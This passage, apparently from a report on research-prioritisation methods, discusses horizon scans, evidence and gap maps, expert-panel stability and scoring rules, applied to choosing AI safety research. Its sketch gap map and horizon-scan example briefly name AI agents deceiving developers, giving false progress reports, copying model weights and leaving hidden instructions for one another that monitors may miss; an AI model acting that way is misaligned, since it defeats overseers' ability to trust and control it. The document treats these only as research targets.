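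### Horizon scans of AI risks

AI safety doesn't seem to have an annual scan like this one. The nearest large exercise is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which also uses anonymous scoring and repeated rounds. But its experts rated how bad each risk was on a fixed list of 24, and the study wasn't designed to identify new risks. The list came from an earlier project that had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, so every item had already appeared in print.

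The study also had trouble with its least familiar item, harm to AI systems themselves. Its severity scale covered ten areas of harm, but none included harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the category for human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk's importance, and the team left the item out of its main chart. A detailed scale makes well-understood risks easier to compare but may not fit unfamiliar ones.

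*Trouble on the horizon*, a paper about invasive species, argues that surveys of hot topics or priority issues aren't horizon scans in themselves, because a horizon scan looks for weak early signals at the margins of current thinking. By that definition, neither Saeri and colleagues' study nor the 2025 survey of research areas is a horizon scan.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses on emerging risks, by which it means risks that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI, whether or not people have heard of them. More than 100 independent experts helped write it, and reviewers from universities, industry, government and civil society commented on the text. This process is a good way to assess the evidence on risks that experts have already noticed. It differs from Sutherland's procedure, in which participants must submit obscure issues and then compete to get them onto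 a short list.

AI companies could use the results of a scan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the companies' written safety policies, including how they deal with new risks discovered after release. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, got 25% on this measure. It regularly reviews its policy and names two risks it might add, advanced manipulation and AI systems that make critical decisions without supervision. But it has no defined process for deciding when to add a new risk or for including it in its risk modelling. The evaluators recommend that when a new kind of risk is discovered, companies redo the modelling for any existing capabilities it might affect.

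Biological engineering is a better model for AI safety than conservation is, since it is also a fast-moving technology that people could misuse. For *A transatlantic perspective*, 27 participants from universities, industry, government policy and security followed Sutherland's procedure and published 20 issues. The later 2020 scan was more diverse, but its organisers admitted that it still under-represented industry, policymakers and the communities affected. The same gap would be a serious problem in an AI scan, because so much of the early evidence is inside companies.

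### Using a scan alongside a ranking

A scan of AI risks would help decide what to include in a ranking. A panel could spend a few months asking people who see AI systems in use, such as security staff, insurers, teachers and hospital managers, what has surprised them. The first conservation panel included someone from Lloyd's, the insurance market, and the 2016 panel included journalists.

Horizon issues describe developments, but funders need research questions, so the results would need some work before anyone could rank them. Suppose the panel flags AI agents leaving instructions for one another in shared files. Someone would then have to turn this into questions, such as how often it happens and whether existing monitors detect it. Experts could rate those questions for importance and tractability along with the established areas.

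In *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, 12 environmental organisations rated 15 issues from a horizon scan on how much each would affect their work and how urgently they needed to consider it. They also named triggers, events that would make them change their ratings. To take an invented example, a company might decide to do nothing until somebody documents a case outside the laboratory, and then start a study within a month. Triggers let an organisation ignore an issue for now without forgetting it, which is a sensible way to treat most speculative threats.

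The two exercises should use separate scores. Overseeing AI agents came fourth in the 2025 survey, but it would score badly in a scan because everyone in the field already knows about it. If organisers added novelty to the survey's promise score, they would rank important work lower because it was familiar. It would be better to reserve a small part of the budget for early studies of issues found by the scan and use the survey ranking to help allocate the rest.

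Horizon scans would need some changes to work for AI. A yearly cycle may be too slow. Publishing an obscure threat could also alert attackers to it, so the organisers would need a way to pass some issues privately to the companies or governments that could act on them. There is a precedent for withholding an issue, since the conservation team left out one that raised ethical concerns, though it had to do so only once in 2026.

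An AI panel should also keep every issue it rejects, along with the scores. After two or three years, reviewers could check whether the published issues had developed further than the rejected ones. The reviewers should agree beforehand on how to judge whether an issue has emerged, and most of them should come from outside the panel.

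## Evidence and gap maps: counting studies instead of asking for opinions

An evidence and gap map is a grid of existing studies that shows where evidence is plentiful, sparse or absent. The rows are usually interventions and the columns outcomes, so a map on homelessness might have a row for addiction services and a column for housing stability. Jucker and colleagues measured research effort in conservation by counting the reviews on each question. A map breaks that kind of count down by intervention and outcome.

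The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds studies of development programmes, introduced the name in 2010. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy, began adopting the format in 2018.

### How to build a map

White, Albers and colleagues (2020), in *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*, call the choice of rows and columns the most important stage of making a map. They advise four to six main headings for the rows and the same for the columns, each with four to six subheadings. They warn that the people a team consults will push for more categories because they want to see their own programmes named.

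The number of gaps depends partly on how many rows and columns the team chooses. Suppose a team finds 300 studies and each belongs in one cell. A grid of 25 rows by 25 columns has 625 cells, so at least 325 would be empty. The same studies could fill every cell of a five-by-five grid.

The rest of the work resembles a systematic review:

1. The team searches several databases, the reference lists of recent studies, and registers of studies still under way.
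2. Two people screen each record against written rules about which studies belong.
3. Two people code each study by intervention, outcome, design, place and population.
4. The team grades the quality of the studies with a checklist.
5. Software plots the studies as bubbles. A bigger bubble means more studies, and its colour can show their quality. Clicking on a cell brings up the list.

Screening for an evidence and gap map is slow because a team may have 15,000 to 30,000 records to go through, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a typical review, according to the *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*. The guidance gives 6 to 12 months as a realistic time for producing the whole map.

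Teams often cut back on quality grading. Campbell recommends it but doesn't require it, and 3ie grades only the systematic reviews on its maps. Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues (2017) explain in *3ie evidence gap maps* that grading one impact evaluation takes two to four hours, and a map can include hundreds. Grading 500 studies would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. A large bubble may therefore represent many weak studies. Most maps also leave out the results, so ten studies in a cell could all have found that the programme failed.

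Fredlund, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, mapped existing evidence and gap maps. They screened 2,227 titles and abstracts, checked 686 records in full and included 145 studies. The rows of their map are research areas and the columns are years of publication. Health accounts for 67% of the studies, while homelessness and software engineering have one each. The team created rows only for the areas it found, to avoid a grid full of uninformative gaps, so the map doesn't show which fields have no evidence and gap maps.

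### Three reasons for an empty cell

Snilstveit and colleagues separate "absolute gaps", where few or no impact evaluations exist, from "synthesis gaps", where many exist but there is no recent, good review of them. This distinction helps a funder decide what kind of work to commission, but not whether the topic is worth funding.

Some cells are empty because researchers have neglected something important. A 3ie map on agricultural risk, for example, showed little evidence on how to get farmers to take up crop insurance. Other cells are empty because nobody needs the study. Campbell's homelessness map has a row for end-of-life care and a column for public attitudes, and few people would expect better care for dying patients to change public opinion about homelessness. Cells can also be empty because the study can't be done. Researchers can't ethically test a child protection measure by leaving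 some children with staff they know to be abusive, and some outcomes are too rare or too distant to measure.

All three look the same on the grid, so a map can't rank priorities by itself. Someone has to judge which empty cells matter and which researchers could fill. A full cell can also hide a gap. When 3ie mapped programmes that teach young people transferable skills, it found no evidence on learner-centred teaching from low- and middle-income countries, where such programmes are common.

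Map-makers rarely explain how they identify gaps. Fredlund and colleagues found that most reports discussed gaps, but only about a third mentioned them in the methods section, and just eight gave any detail on how the team identified them. Three of the eight used the term "gap analysis", each for a different process. They also found no guidance on how to identify gaps.

### Do experts name the same gaps?

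Robinson, Saldanha and McKoy (2011), in *Identification of research gaps from evidence-based guidelines*, searched five cystic fibrosis treatment guidelines and found 62 research gaps. The guideline committees had named only 13 of these as needing research. On the other 49, the evidence was insufficient, so the committees had either made no recommendation or relied on consensus. They may have overlooked these gaps or thought the answers wouldn't be worth the cost, and the count doesn't show which.

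Rowbotham, Smith and colleagues later searched 73 reviews and 21 guidelines on the same disease for *Gaps in the evidence for treatment decisions in cystic fibrosis*. They found 148 gaps, and classed 91 as respiratory and only two as psychosocial. This method finds gaps only in topics that someone has already reviewed or written guidelines for, so a badly neglected topic can appear to have hardly any. The low psychosocial count therefore doesn't show that psychosocial care is well understood.

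*Mapping the gap* (Holliman and Saunders, 2025) started instead from a list of 26 priorities for emergency care that an expert panel in South Africa's Western Cape had agreed in 2021. Holliman and Saunders checked the list against 246 papers that local researchers had published in the previous five years. Only 60 (24%) addressed any of the priorities, even partially. Five priorities had no papers, including two about staff wellbeing, while the one on quality indicators for ambulance care had nine.

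They read this as a possible mismatch between research and need. But as with the James Lind Alliance's Top 10s, a panel that favours unanswered questions will choose priorities that overlap little with past papers. The five priorities with no papers are more informative, because the count supports the panel's judgment on them.

Experts may also see gaps where evidence already exists. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Stakeholder perceptions and scientific evidence linking wildfire mitigation treatments to societal outcomes*, found that forest and wildfire specialists saw a greater need for new evidence than other professional groups did. They recommended new research in some areas, but also better circulation of existing evidence.

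### Whether maps change what researchers do

Most of the evidence consists of success stories from organisations that make maps. After the map on agricultural risk, 3ie funded 14 studies of crop insurance with British aid money. *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture* (White, 2021) describes several more cases. Only 21 of the 264 studies in the first homelessness map were reviews, so a British centre commissioned three new reviews on priority topics. A research programme on agriculture and nutrition required grant applicants to justify their proposals by referring to its map.

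These cases show that funders can use maps, but not what they would have paid for otherwise. White was chief executive of the Campbell Collaboration when he wrote the paper. The organisations he describes had planned a use for their map before they commissioned it, so they were unusually likely to act on the results. In one case, a research centre that co-wrote a map on disability later won the government contract to produce more evidence on the subject, which is a possible conflict of interest. Fredlund and colleagues found little research on how useful maps are in decision making.

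### A small map for AI safety

A map of AI safety research could use methods as rows and types of failure as columns. In this sketch, each cell contains the question a study would answer. A finished map would show the number of studies instead.

| Method | Helping with cyberattacks | Deceiving developers | Theft of model weights | Gradual loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Does the model still refuse when attackers rephrase requests? | Does training reduce deception or only hide it? | Not relevant | No direct test |
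| Interpretability | Do internal signals reveal a harmful request? | Do they reveal a lie that the output conceals? | Not relevant | No direct test |
| Monitoring of agents | Does the monitor catch an attack under way? | Does it catch false progress reports? | Does it catch an agent copying the weights? | No direct test |
| Access controls | Do they keep banned users out? | Not relevant | Can a hired team of hackers get through? | No direct test |

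A funder who filled the emptiest cells first would start with the irrelevant ones and the last column. Nobody can run an experiment in which a whole society loses control to AI, however important that outcome is. Researchers could study something smaller, such as whether office staff stop checking an AI system's decisions after a few months, but the map would need to label this as indirect evidence.

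To count as a study, a paper should apply a named method to a particular model, measure a particular failure, and compare the result with what happens without the method. This excludes papers that only propose a method and benchmarks that only measure how often models fail, although the benchmarks could have their own map.

Several papers from one experiment should count once. The *Guidance* reports that one trial of a housing programme in five Canadian cities accounts for around 20 of the primary studies in the homelessness map.

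Quality could start as five yes/no questions:

- Does the paper report how uncertain its results are?
- Did anyone try hard to defeat the method?
- Did it work on more than one model?
- Does the published code run?
- Has an independent team repeated the result?

Four or five yeses could count as high quality, two or three as medium, and fewer as low. The map should also let users filter by the date of the newest model tested, because a monitor that worked on 2024 agents might fail on current ones.

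### What existing maps cover

The nearest thing to a gap map in AI safety is *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), which reviews only research on AI safety for young people. It sets risks against countermeasures in a grid and records whether researchers had only proposed each countermeasure, had designed or built it, or had evaluated it. Other maps should record this too, because many AI safety papers describe ideas that nobody has tested. The countermeasures come from an existing taxonomy with 23 subcategories, which could also supply the rows of a broader map. One person extracted the data from the papers, whereas Campbell's method uses two.

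Two broader reviews also classify papers by risk and by mitigation. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) mainly covers peer-reviewed work, plus some newer papers found by following references. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) covers both AI safety and AI ethics. In its sample, only the safety papers used terms for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks, while the ethics papers discussed current effects on workers and the environment much more. A map that included only self-described safety research might therefore show a gap on labour conditions that ethics researchers have already begun to fill.

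The 24 kinds of risk in Saeri and colleagues' study come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which is a database of risks, not studies. They could serve as columns. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) used them in this way to check which ones OpenAI's safety policy had prioritised for evaluation.

Researchers don't agree on which papers belong in such a map. *Whose Safety?* compares its labels with those in *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026), which filtered papers by keyword and used a language model to sort them into safety and ethics. Of the 1,882 matched papers that *Mind the Gap!* labels as safety, only 27.3% count as safety under the definition in *Whose Safety?*. Another 31.0% fall under reliability, which includes robustness and verification, and 32.1% are general machine learning papers, some of which use safety vocabulary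 in another sense. Counting reliability as safety would raise the overlap to 58.3%. Agreement on ethics is much higher, at 81.1%. A map's inclusion rules could therefore change the apparent size of the field severalfold.

Any map built from published papers will also miss work that companies keep private. A trusted outsider could ask companies, in confidence, how many unpublished studies they have in each cell, and publish only the totals. The totals wouldn't reveal any results, but they might stop a funder from paying for something that several companies have already tried.

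### Letting language models do the screening

Language models could make yearly updates affordable. Few teams plan updates. Only 14 of the 145 studies that Fredlund and colleagues reviewed mentioned any. When a model screens papers, both its sensitivity (the share of relevant papers it keeps) and its specificity (the share of irrelevant papers it rejects) matter.

*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) collects results from earlier tests. In one of them, two OpenAI models screened papers for the same two reviews:

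| Model | Review | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | First | 90.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4 | First | 80.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Second | 95.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | Second | 87.5% | 85.5% |

Suppose a search returns 20,000 records, of which 500 are relevant. At the first review's rates, GPT-3.5 would miss 50 relevant papers and pass about 5,700 irrelevant ones to the human team. GPT-4 would pass only 78 irrelevant papers but miss 97 relevant ones.

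On a gap map, missing papers does more harm than reading a few extra ones, because missed papers can make a cell look empty when it isn't. If GPT-4 missed papers at random, a cell with one study would have a 19% chance of looking empty, and a cell with two studies about a 4% chance. But the misses are unlikely to be random, because a model that doesn't recognise the vocabulary of a new line of research could miss every paper in the cell.

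Results elsewhere vary widely. In a test on about 24,000 titles and abstracts from six clinical reviews, GPT-4 kept 76% of the relevant papers. In another test, screening kept all the relevant papers and rejected between 85.6% and 93% of the irrelevant ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so current models may well do better. A mapping team should measure its own error rate by having people screen a random sample, including papers the model rejected.

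Extra training may improve a model's screening. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for a review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant papers found with the share of selected papers that are relevant, rose by about 81% after this training. That is a relative gain over a low starting score, and the training requires human ratings. An existing map already has those ratings, so this approach suits updating a map better than making a new one.

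In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), adding a second model to check the first improved sensitivity only modestly but made the confidence scores much more accurate. A team could then read the doubtful abstracts itself and leave the clear ones to the software.

### Combining a map with a panel

A panel can supply the judgments about importance and feasibility that a map lacks, and some health projects have used both. *An approach for setting evidence-based and stakeholder-informed research priorities* (Rehfuess, Durão and colleagues, 2015) describes a consortium working on African health care. Its members and policymakers first chose tuberculosis, diabetes, high blood pressure and road injuries as priority areas. The consortium then mapped the evidence in those areas to find specific questions, and wrote study protocols for a grant proposal. Choosing the areas first saves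 a lot of screening, but the map can't show gaps in areas the panel left out.

A few of the teams in Fredlund and colleagues' review worked in the opposite order, first mapping a whole field and then having a panel rank the gaps. This gives neglected topics a better chance, provided the grid has a place for them.

AI safety could use a panel both before and after the mapping. Beforehand, people who rely on safety research would help choose the columns, much as patients propose questions in a priority setting partnership. Afterward, specialists would strike out the irrelevant cells and mark those that allow only indirect evidence. The panel would then rate the importance and tractability of the remaining cells, including those with many studies that are weak or out of date. The study counts could also replace the rough search for existing work in a cost-effectiveness formula like that of Gekker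 and colleagues.

The panel should rate importance before it sees the counts. Otherwise some members may take a crowded cell as a sign that the topic matters, and others may favour an empty one just because it is empty. To rate tractability, members need to see the studies themselves, because five failed attempts at a problem and five partial successes would produce the same bubble on the map.

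## How stable expert rankings are when the panel or the method changes

A panel's priority list might have been different if other people had taken part. Organisers can rarely repeat an exercise with a new panel, but they can rerun the calculation on different selections of the original participants and see how much the list changes.

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) tested how panel size affects rankings, using a CHNRI exercise on newborn health in which 91 experts had scored 205 research ideas. They used the bootstrap, which treats a sample as a stand-in for the population it came from. A computer picks one of the 91 experts at random, puts that person back and repeats until the panel reaches the chosen size, so some experts can appear more than once and others not at all. They drew 1,000 panels of each size, from 15 to 90 scorers, and compared each panel's ranking with the ranking from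 all 91.

| Scorers per drawn panel | Median overlap with the original top 20 | Range for the middle half of panels |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | not given |
| 50 | 14 | 13.5–15 |
| 55 | 15 | 14–16 |
| 90 | 16 | 15–16 |

Random scoring would produce an overlap of about two, so even 15 scorers do much better than chance. With 45 scorers, the median rank correlation between the new and original orders of all 205 ideas reached 0.95, where 1 means the orders are identical.

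The correlation makes the list look more stable than the overlap does, because most of the 205 ideas are clearly better or worse than most of the others, and almost any panel will get those comparisons right. But a funder who can afford 20 projects cares more about the ideas near 20th place, and the top 20 chosen by a panel of 55 typically leaves out five of the original 20. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens acknowledge that their definition of a stable list, at least 15 out of 20, was arbitrary.

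Even the panels of 90 missed four of the original top 20. The computer draws experts with replacement, so a panel of 90 contains only about 57 different people. The comparison is also with a fixed list, whereas two new panels of 55 would each have random errors and would probably share fewer than 15 of their top 20.

### Repeatable but possibly wrong

The bootstrap shows how much a list depends on which members of the pool take part, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole pool shares. If all 91 experts overrate a treatment because they learned about it from the same flawed trial, every panel drawn from them will overrate it too, and its high position will look stable.

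Panels drawn from the people who scored also can't represent those who never answered. Yoshida counts 501 non-scorers in the newborn exercise, more than five times the number of scorers. If people with a project in the area were more eager to take part, every drawn panel would have that bias.

Rudan, Yoshida and Cousens tested accuracy as Dalkey had at RAND, by asking questions with known answers. They put numerical questions to about 200 people with the same specialism. The group's average was close to the truth in its own field, less accurate on general knowledge and entirely inaccurate in an unrelated specialist field. Letting unsure people skip questions improved the results. Rudan sees this as strong support for letting only experts score ideas. It is certainly a good argument for letting scorers leave blanks, but recalling established facts is a different skill from predicting what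 a study will find.

### When a different kind of expert answers

Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens also compared the researchers among the 91 scorers with everyone else (policymakers, donors, programme managers and health practitioners), and scorers based in high-income countries with those in low- and middle-income countries.

| Groups compared | Scorers | Median total score | Ideas in both top 20s |
|---|---|---|---|
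| Researchers and others | 61 and 30 | 62 and 64 | 10 |
| Richer and poorer countries | 53 and 38 | 57 and 72 | 8 |

Researchers and non-researchers gave almost the same scores on average, yet half of the items in their top 20 lists differed. Similar averages are therefore weak evidence that two groups want the same research.

Small groups would disagree somewhat even if they had identical views. To allow for this, one could split the 91 scorers at random into groups of 53 and 38, count the shared ideas, and repeat many times. If random groups typically shared 12 ideas, sharing only eight would point to a real difference between countries. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens instead compared the overlaps with their bootstrap results, and concluded that country probably made a considerable difference and professional background a smaller one. That comparison exaggerates both effects, because the bootstrap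 measured agreement with the full list rather than agreement between two separate groups.

The top of the list varied little between groups of scorers. The five highest-ranked ideas overall were in the top 20 of all four groups, and the same idea came first in each. Lower rankings depended more on which countries the scorers came from. Scorers from richer countries ranked one idea third, and it came sixth overall, but it missed the top 20 in poorer countries. Another idea came fourth in poorer countries but missed the overall top 20. The overall list shares 17 ideas with the richer countries' list and 11 with the poorer countries' list, although most newborn deaths happen in poorer countries. A larger panel with the same mix of people would have produced the same imbalance, with less random error.

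Scorers in poorer countries were also more optimistic on every criterion, by 7 points (answerability) to 24 points (equity). This matters little when everyone scores every idea, because a generous scorer raises them all, but it matters more in a survey like that of O'Brien and colleagues, where different people rated different areas. An area that deserves a 4 on both questions would have a promise score of 16 and rank about 19th. If its raters were all half a point more generous than everyone else, it would score 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 and rank second.

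A simple remedy is to give every respondent the same five or six areas to rate alongside their own. The organisers could then see who rates generously and adjust for it. The shared areas should be well-known topics, such as red-teaming, so that every respondent knows enough to judge them.

### The rule of 45 to 55 experts

The 2016 newborn study has become the basis for a rule that 45 to 55 scorers are enough. In his 2025 history of the method, Rudan writes that beyond this number, adding even hundreds of scorers who know the subject cannot produce a statistically significantly different ranking. The newborn study did not test statistical significance, and its comparison of countries suggests that a few hundred knowledgeable people from poorer countries could change the top 20 a good deal.

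Yoshida's 2019 thesis repeated the analysis on three more exercises and got very different numbers. The chance column below shows the overlap expected between two random selections of 20 ideas.

| Exercise | Scorers | Ideas | Panel size for an overlap of 15 | Overlap by chance | Panel size for a correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn health | 91 | 205 | 55 | 2 | 45 |
| Maternal and perinatal health | 130 | 190 | 125 | 2 | 110 |
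| Disability | 50 | 83 | 20 | 5 | 50 (reached 0.94) |
| Quality of care for women and newborns | 270 | 30 | 5 | 13 | 150 |

The figure of five scorers for quality of care means very little, because that exercise had only 30 ideas and two people choosing 20 of them at random would agree on about 13. The same exercise needed 150 scorers for a stable order because the experts gave nearly all the ideas high and similar scores. The average was 85%, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of only four points.

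The maternal and perinatal health list needed more than twice as many scorers as the newborn health list, although the two were about the same length. Yoshida suggests that the broad scope of maternal and perinatal health, from abortion to health systems, may be the reason. She concluded that the results varied too much to recommend a panel size.

She also points out that the experts were invited for their interest in a particular health area, which may have made them agree sooner than a broader group would. In two of the exercises, including the one on newborn health, every scorer saw the ideas in the same order. If people score more carefully or more generously at the start of a long list, that habit will show up as agreement in the bootstrap.

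Rudan writes that an independent group recently replicated the finding in its own priority-setting exercise. He cites *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys* (Manyara, Purvis and colleagues, 2024), but none of the three surveys in that paper set research priorities. Two were about what reports of clinical trials should contain, and the third was about which outcomes burns researchers should measure. Manyara and colleagues drew smaller panels from the first round of each survey, which had between 175 and 553 participants. They counted how many items kept the same median rating but did not compare rankings.

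On average, 68% of medians stayed the same with 20 participants, 76% with 40 and 81% with 60. One survey needed 80 participants to reach 80%. Increasing the number of participants from 80 to 160 added only three percentage points. Manyara and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 participants and describe their results as partly consistent with the CHNRI study. *Establishing a core outcome set for use in trials*, a protocol for a study of childhood asthma, already cites 80 completed surveys as its benchmark and aims to recruit about 180 people to allow for dropouts.

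Older advice allowed for much smaller panels. Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005), in *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, used the bootstrap to expand a panel of 23 healthcare quality experts into simulated panels of 1,000 and 2,000. The results barely changed, so they judged 23 to be enough. But resampling can't add opinions missing from the original 23, who had similar training.

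An AI safety exercise with 105 varied areas probably resembles the maternal health exercise more than the newborn one. Running the bootstrap on the panel's answers as they arrive would be safer than settling on 50 people in advance. Manyara and colleagues suggest using such a check to decide when to stop recruiting or to look for different people. The organisers should run it separately for groups such as academics and company staff, since a stable list for the whole panel may hide a disagreement between them.

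### Intervals, agreement and clusters

Most priority lists give one score per idea, with no indication of uncertainty. Rudan credits Peige Song and Yajie Zhu with three statistical additions to CHNRI that help address this. Song and Zhu were developing them around the time of *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* (Song, Adeloye and colleagues, 2024).

One addition is a 95% confidence interval for each research priority score. A computer draws many panels from the scorers, recalculates the score each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If 60% of 48 scorers answer yes to a question, the interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%. Averaging over several criteria usually narrows it, but neighbouring ideas have very similar scores. If 86 ideas have scores between 20% and 90%, the average gap between one and the next is less than one percentage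 point.

Publishing an interval for each idea's rank would be even more useful. The computer can record where an idea ranks in every drawn panel and report, for instance, that it usually comes between 4th and 19th. Funders could then see that 7th and 12th place are practically the same, which isn't obvious from scores of 81% and 79%.

Song and Zhu also changed how the method measures agreement. The original measure used only the most common answer, so an idea scored 0.6 if 60% of experts gave the same answer, however the other 40% were divided. The new one uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

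agreement = e^(−H), where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of experts giving each answer. Agreement is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0.5 if they split evenly between two. These invented examples show the difference:

| Yes | Undecided | No | Original agreement | Entropy-based agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.51 |

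The new measure uses every answer but ignores how far apart the answers are. The top and bottom rows both score 0.51, although 40% of the experts reject the idea in the top row and none do in the bottom row. The standard deviation would differ between the two rows. Neither agreement measure shows whether an idea is good, since an idea also scores 1 when every expert answers no.

The remaining addition is cluster analysis, which groups scorers who gave similar answers. Song and Zhu used hierarchical clustering, which typically pairs the most similar scorers first and then merges the pairs into larger groups. It can reveal divisions that nobody thought to ask about. In an AI safety panel, for example, people who expect very capable AI within three years might score alike whether they work at a university or a company. The organisers could then recalculate the list without each cluster in turn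 to see how much the list depends on that cluster.

A cluster doesn't prove bias, because people can agree for good reasons. The technique also needs scorers who have judged many of the same ideas. It would work poorly on the 2025 AI safety survey, where two respondents who chose different categories had no ratings in common.

### How precise the 2025 survey is

We can work out roughly how precise the 2025 scores are. The standard error of an average is the amount by which it would typically vary from one random panel to another, and it equals the standard deviation of the ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters. For a promise score, the approximate formula is:

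standard error of promise = √[(tractability × standard error of importance)² + (importance × standard error of tractability)²]

The area on evaluating deception and scheming came third, with 4.75 for importance and 4.25 for tractability from four raters each. Its promise score is 20.2. The survey doesn't give its standard deviations, so assume 0.8 for both ratings. Each average then has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √4 = 0.4, and the promise score has a standard error of:

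√[(4.25 × 0.4)² + (4.75 × 0.4)²] = √(2.89 + 3.61) ≈ 2.5

The first- and fifth-ranked areas in the survey are only 2.1 points apart. If respondents who rated importance highly also tended to rate tractability highly, the standard error would be larger, up to 3.6.

We can check the assumption of 0.8, because the ratings are whole numbers. Four ratings that average 4.75 must be 5, 5, 5 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. Three sets of ratings average 4.25:

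| Possible tractability ratings | Standard deviation | Standard error of promise |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 4, 4 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 5, 5, 4, 3 | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 2 | 1.50 | 3.7 |

So the estimate of 2.5 is reasonable, though the true figure could be lower or higher. O'Brien and colleagues did publish variances (squared standard deviations) for 15 areas, the five with the most agreement and the ten with the least. Some of them give these results:

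| Area | Rank | Raters | Promise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 4 | 9 | 19.70 | 1.4 |
| Unmeasured or latent capabilities | 6 | 16 | 18.59 | 0.8 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 6–7 | 18.29 | 1.4 |
| Datacentre security | 34 | 7 | 14.20 | 3.0 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 12 | 13.06 | 2.5 |

Datacentre security's score, plus or minus two standard errors, ranges from about 8 to 20, which covers nearly the whole ranking. More raters would narrow this range but might not settle the disagreement. If half the experts think datacentre security is essential and half think it's a distraction, the average describes nobody's view. A funder would learn more by asking both sides for their reasons.

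All three people who rated the importance of the top-ranked area, forecasting what larger models will be able to do, gave it a 5. Its standard deviation for importance is therefore zero, but three identical answers don't make the score certain. If a fourth person had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 20.19 and it would have lost first place. A 3 would have put it in a tie for fourth.

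A comparison of two areas has to allow for the errors in both scores. With four raters per area and a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two high-scoring areas has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a funder should rely on it only if it is about 7 points or more. By that standard, the top area is clearly ahead only of those ranked about 35th or lower. The survey can support favouring the top third over the bottom third, but the order within the top 15, which spans 4.25 points, is close to arbitrary.

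Separating first place from fifth would take about 46 raters per area, a number that happens to be near the bottom of the CHNRI rule's range. Rating all 105 areas would then take more than 4,800 assessments, almost nine times the 546 that O'Brien and colleagues collected. A second round covering only the 20 or 30 leading areas would take fewer. These calculations don't account for the roughly 90% of invited experts who didn't reply, or for respondents' stakes in the areas they rated.

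### Multiply, average or exclude

The same ratings can produce different rankings under different rules. The table ranks six areas from the 2025 survey relative to one another. The last column leaves out any area that scores below 4 on either rating.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Position by product | Position by average | Position with a minimum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how LLMs reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 1 | 1 | out |
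| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Pluralistic value alignment | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 4 | 5 | out |
| Better ways to elicit human feedback | 3.60 | 3.67 | 5 | 6 | out |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 6 | 4 | out |

A little algebra shows when multiplying and averaging will disagree:

importance × tractability = average² − (gap ÷ 2)²

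Multiplying an area's two ratings gives a lower score the further apart they are, even if their average is the same. Access control's ratings average 3.75 and differ by 2, so their product is 13.06, while two ratings of 3.75 would give 14.06. Most areas have small gaps between their ratings, so multiplying and averaging produce similar rankings overall. Access control has the biggest gap in the survey's list of important but difficult areas, and it rises from 44th out of 76 to joint 36th if we average instead of multiplying.

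A minimum score has a much bigger effect, and it makes the problem of small panels worse. Four raters gave control mechanisms an average importance score of 4.00. If one of them had scored the area one point lower, the average would have been 3.75, and the area would have been excluded instead of ranking first in the last column.

O'Brien and colleagues say they applied this minimum of 4 to choose their 15 most promising areas, but the published list is the top 15 by product, and two of its areas miss the minimum. Understanding how LLMs reason scored 3.50 for tractability, and safety in multi-agent interactions scored 3.86. Exactly 15 areas meet the minimum, so applying it would replace those two with pluralistic value alignment and a topic on transparency and communication between AI agents.

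A less obvious weakness of multiplication is that the result depends on how the survey numbers its answers. The survey counts "strongly disagree" as 1, but could just as well count it as 0. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same answers would move evaluation methodology ahead of understanding how LLMs reason, and access control would drop from 44th to 48th. Averages don't have this problem, because subtracting 1 from every rating lowers every average equally.

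The right rule for combining scores depends on what the funder wants, so calculation alone can't identify it. Multiplying makes sense if tractability is roughly the chance of success and importance is the size of the benefit, although agreement on a five-point scale measures neither directly. A minimum score makes sense if a project below it would be useless. Organisers should choose the rule before they see the ratings, and also publish the results under one or two other rules. An area that does well under every rule is a safer choice than one that does well under only one.

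### Language models as scorers

Language models could score thousands of ideas, which would remove the practical limit that human fatigue puts on the number of ratings. Song and colleagues compared a human panel's priorities for pandemic preparedness with ChatGPT's. Rudan, a co-author, reports striking similarities and interesting differences, and argues that people can be more confident in a priority when humans and AI agree on it.

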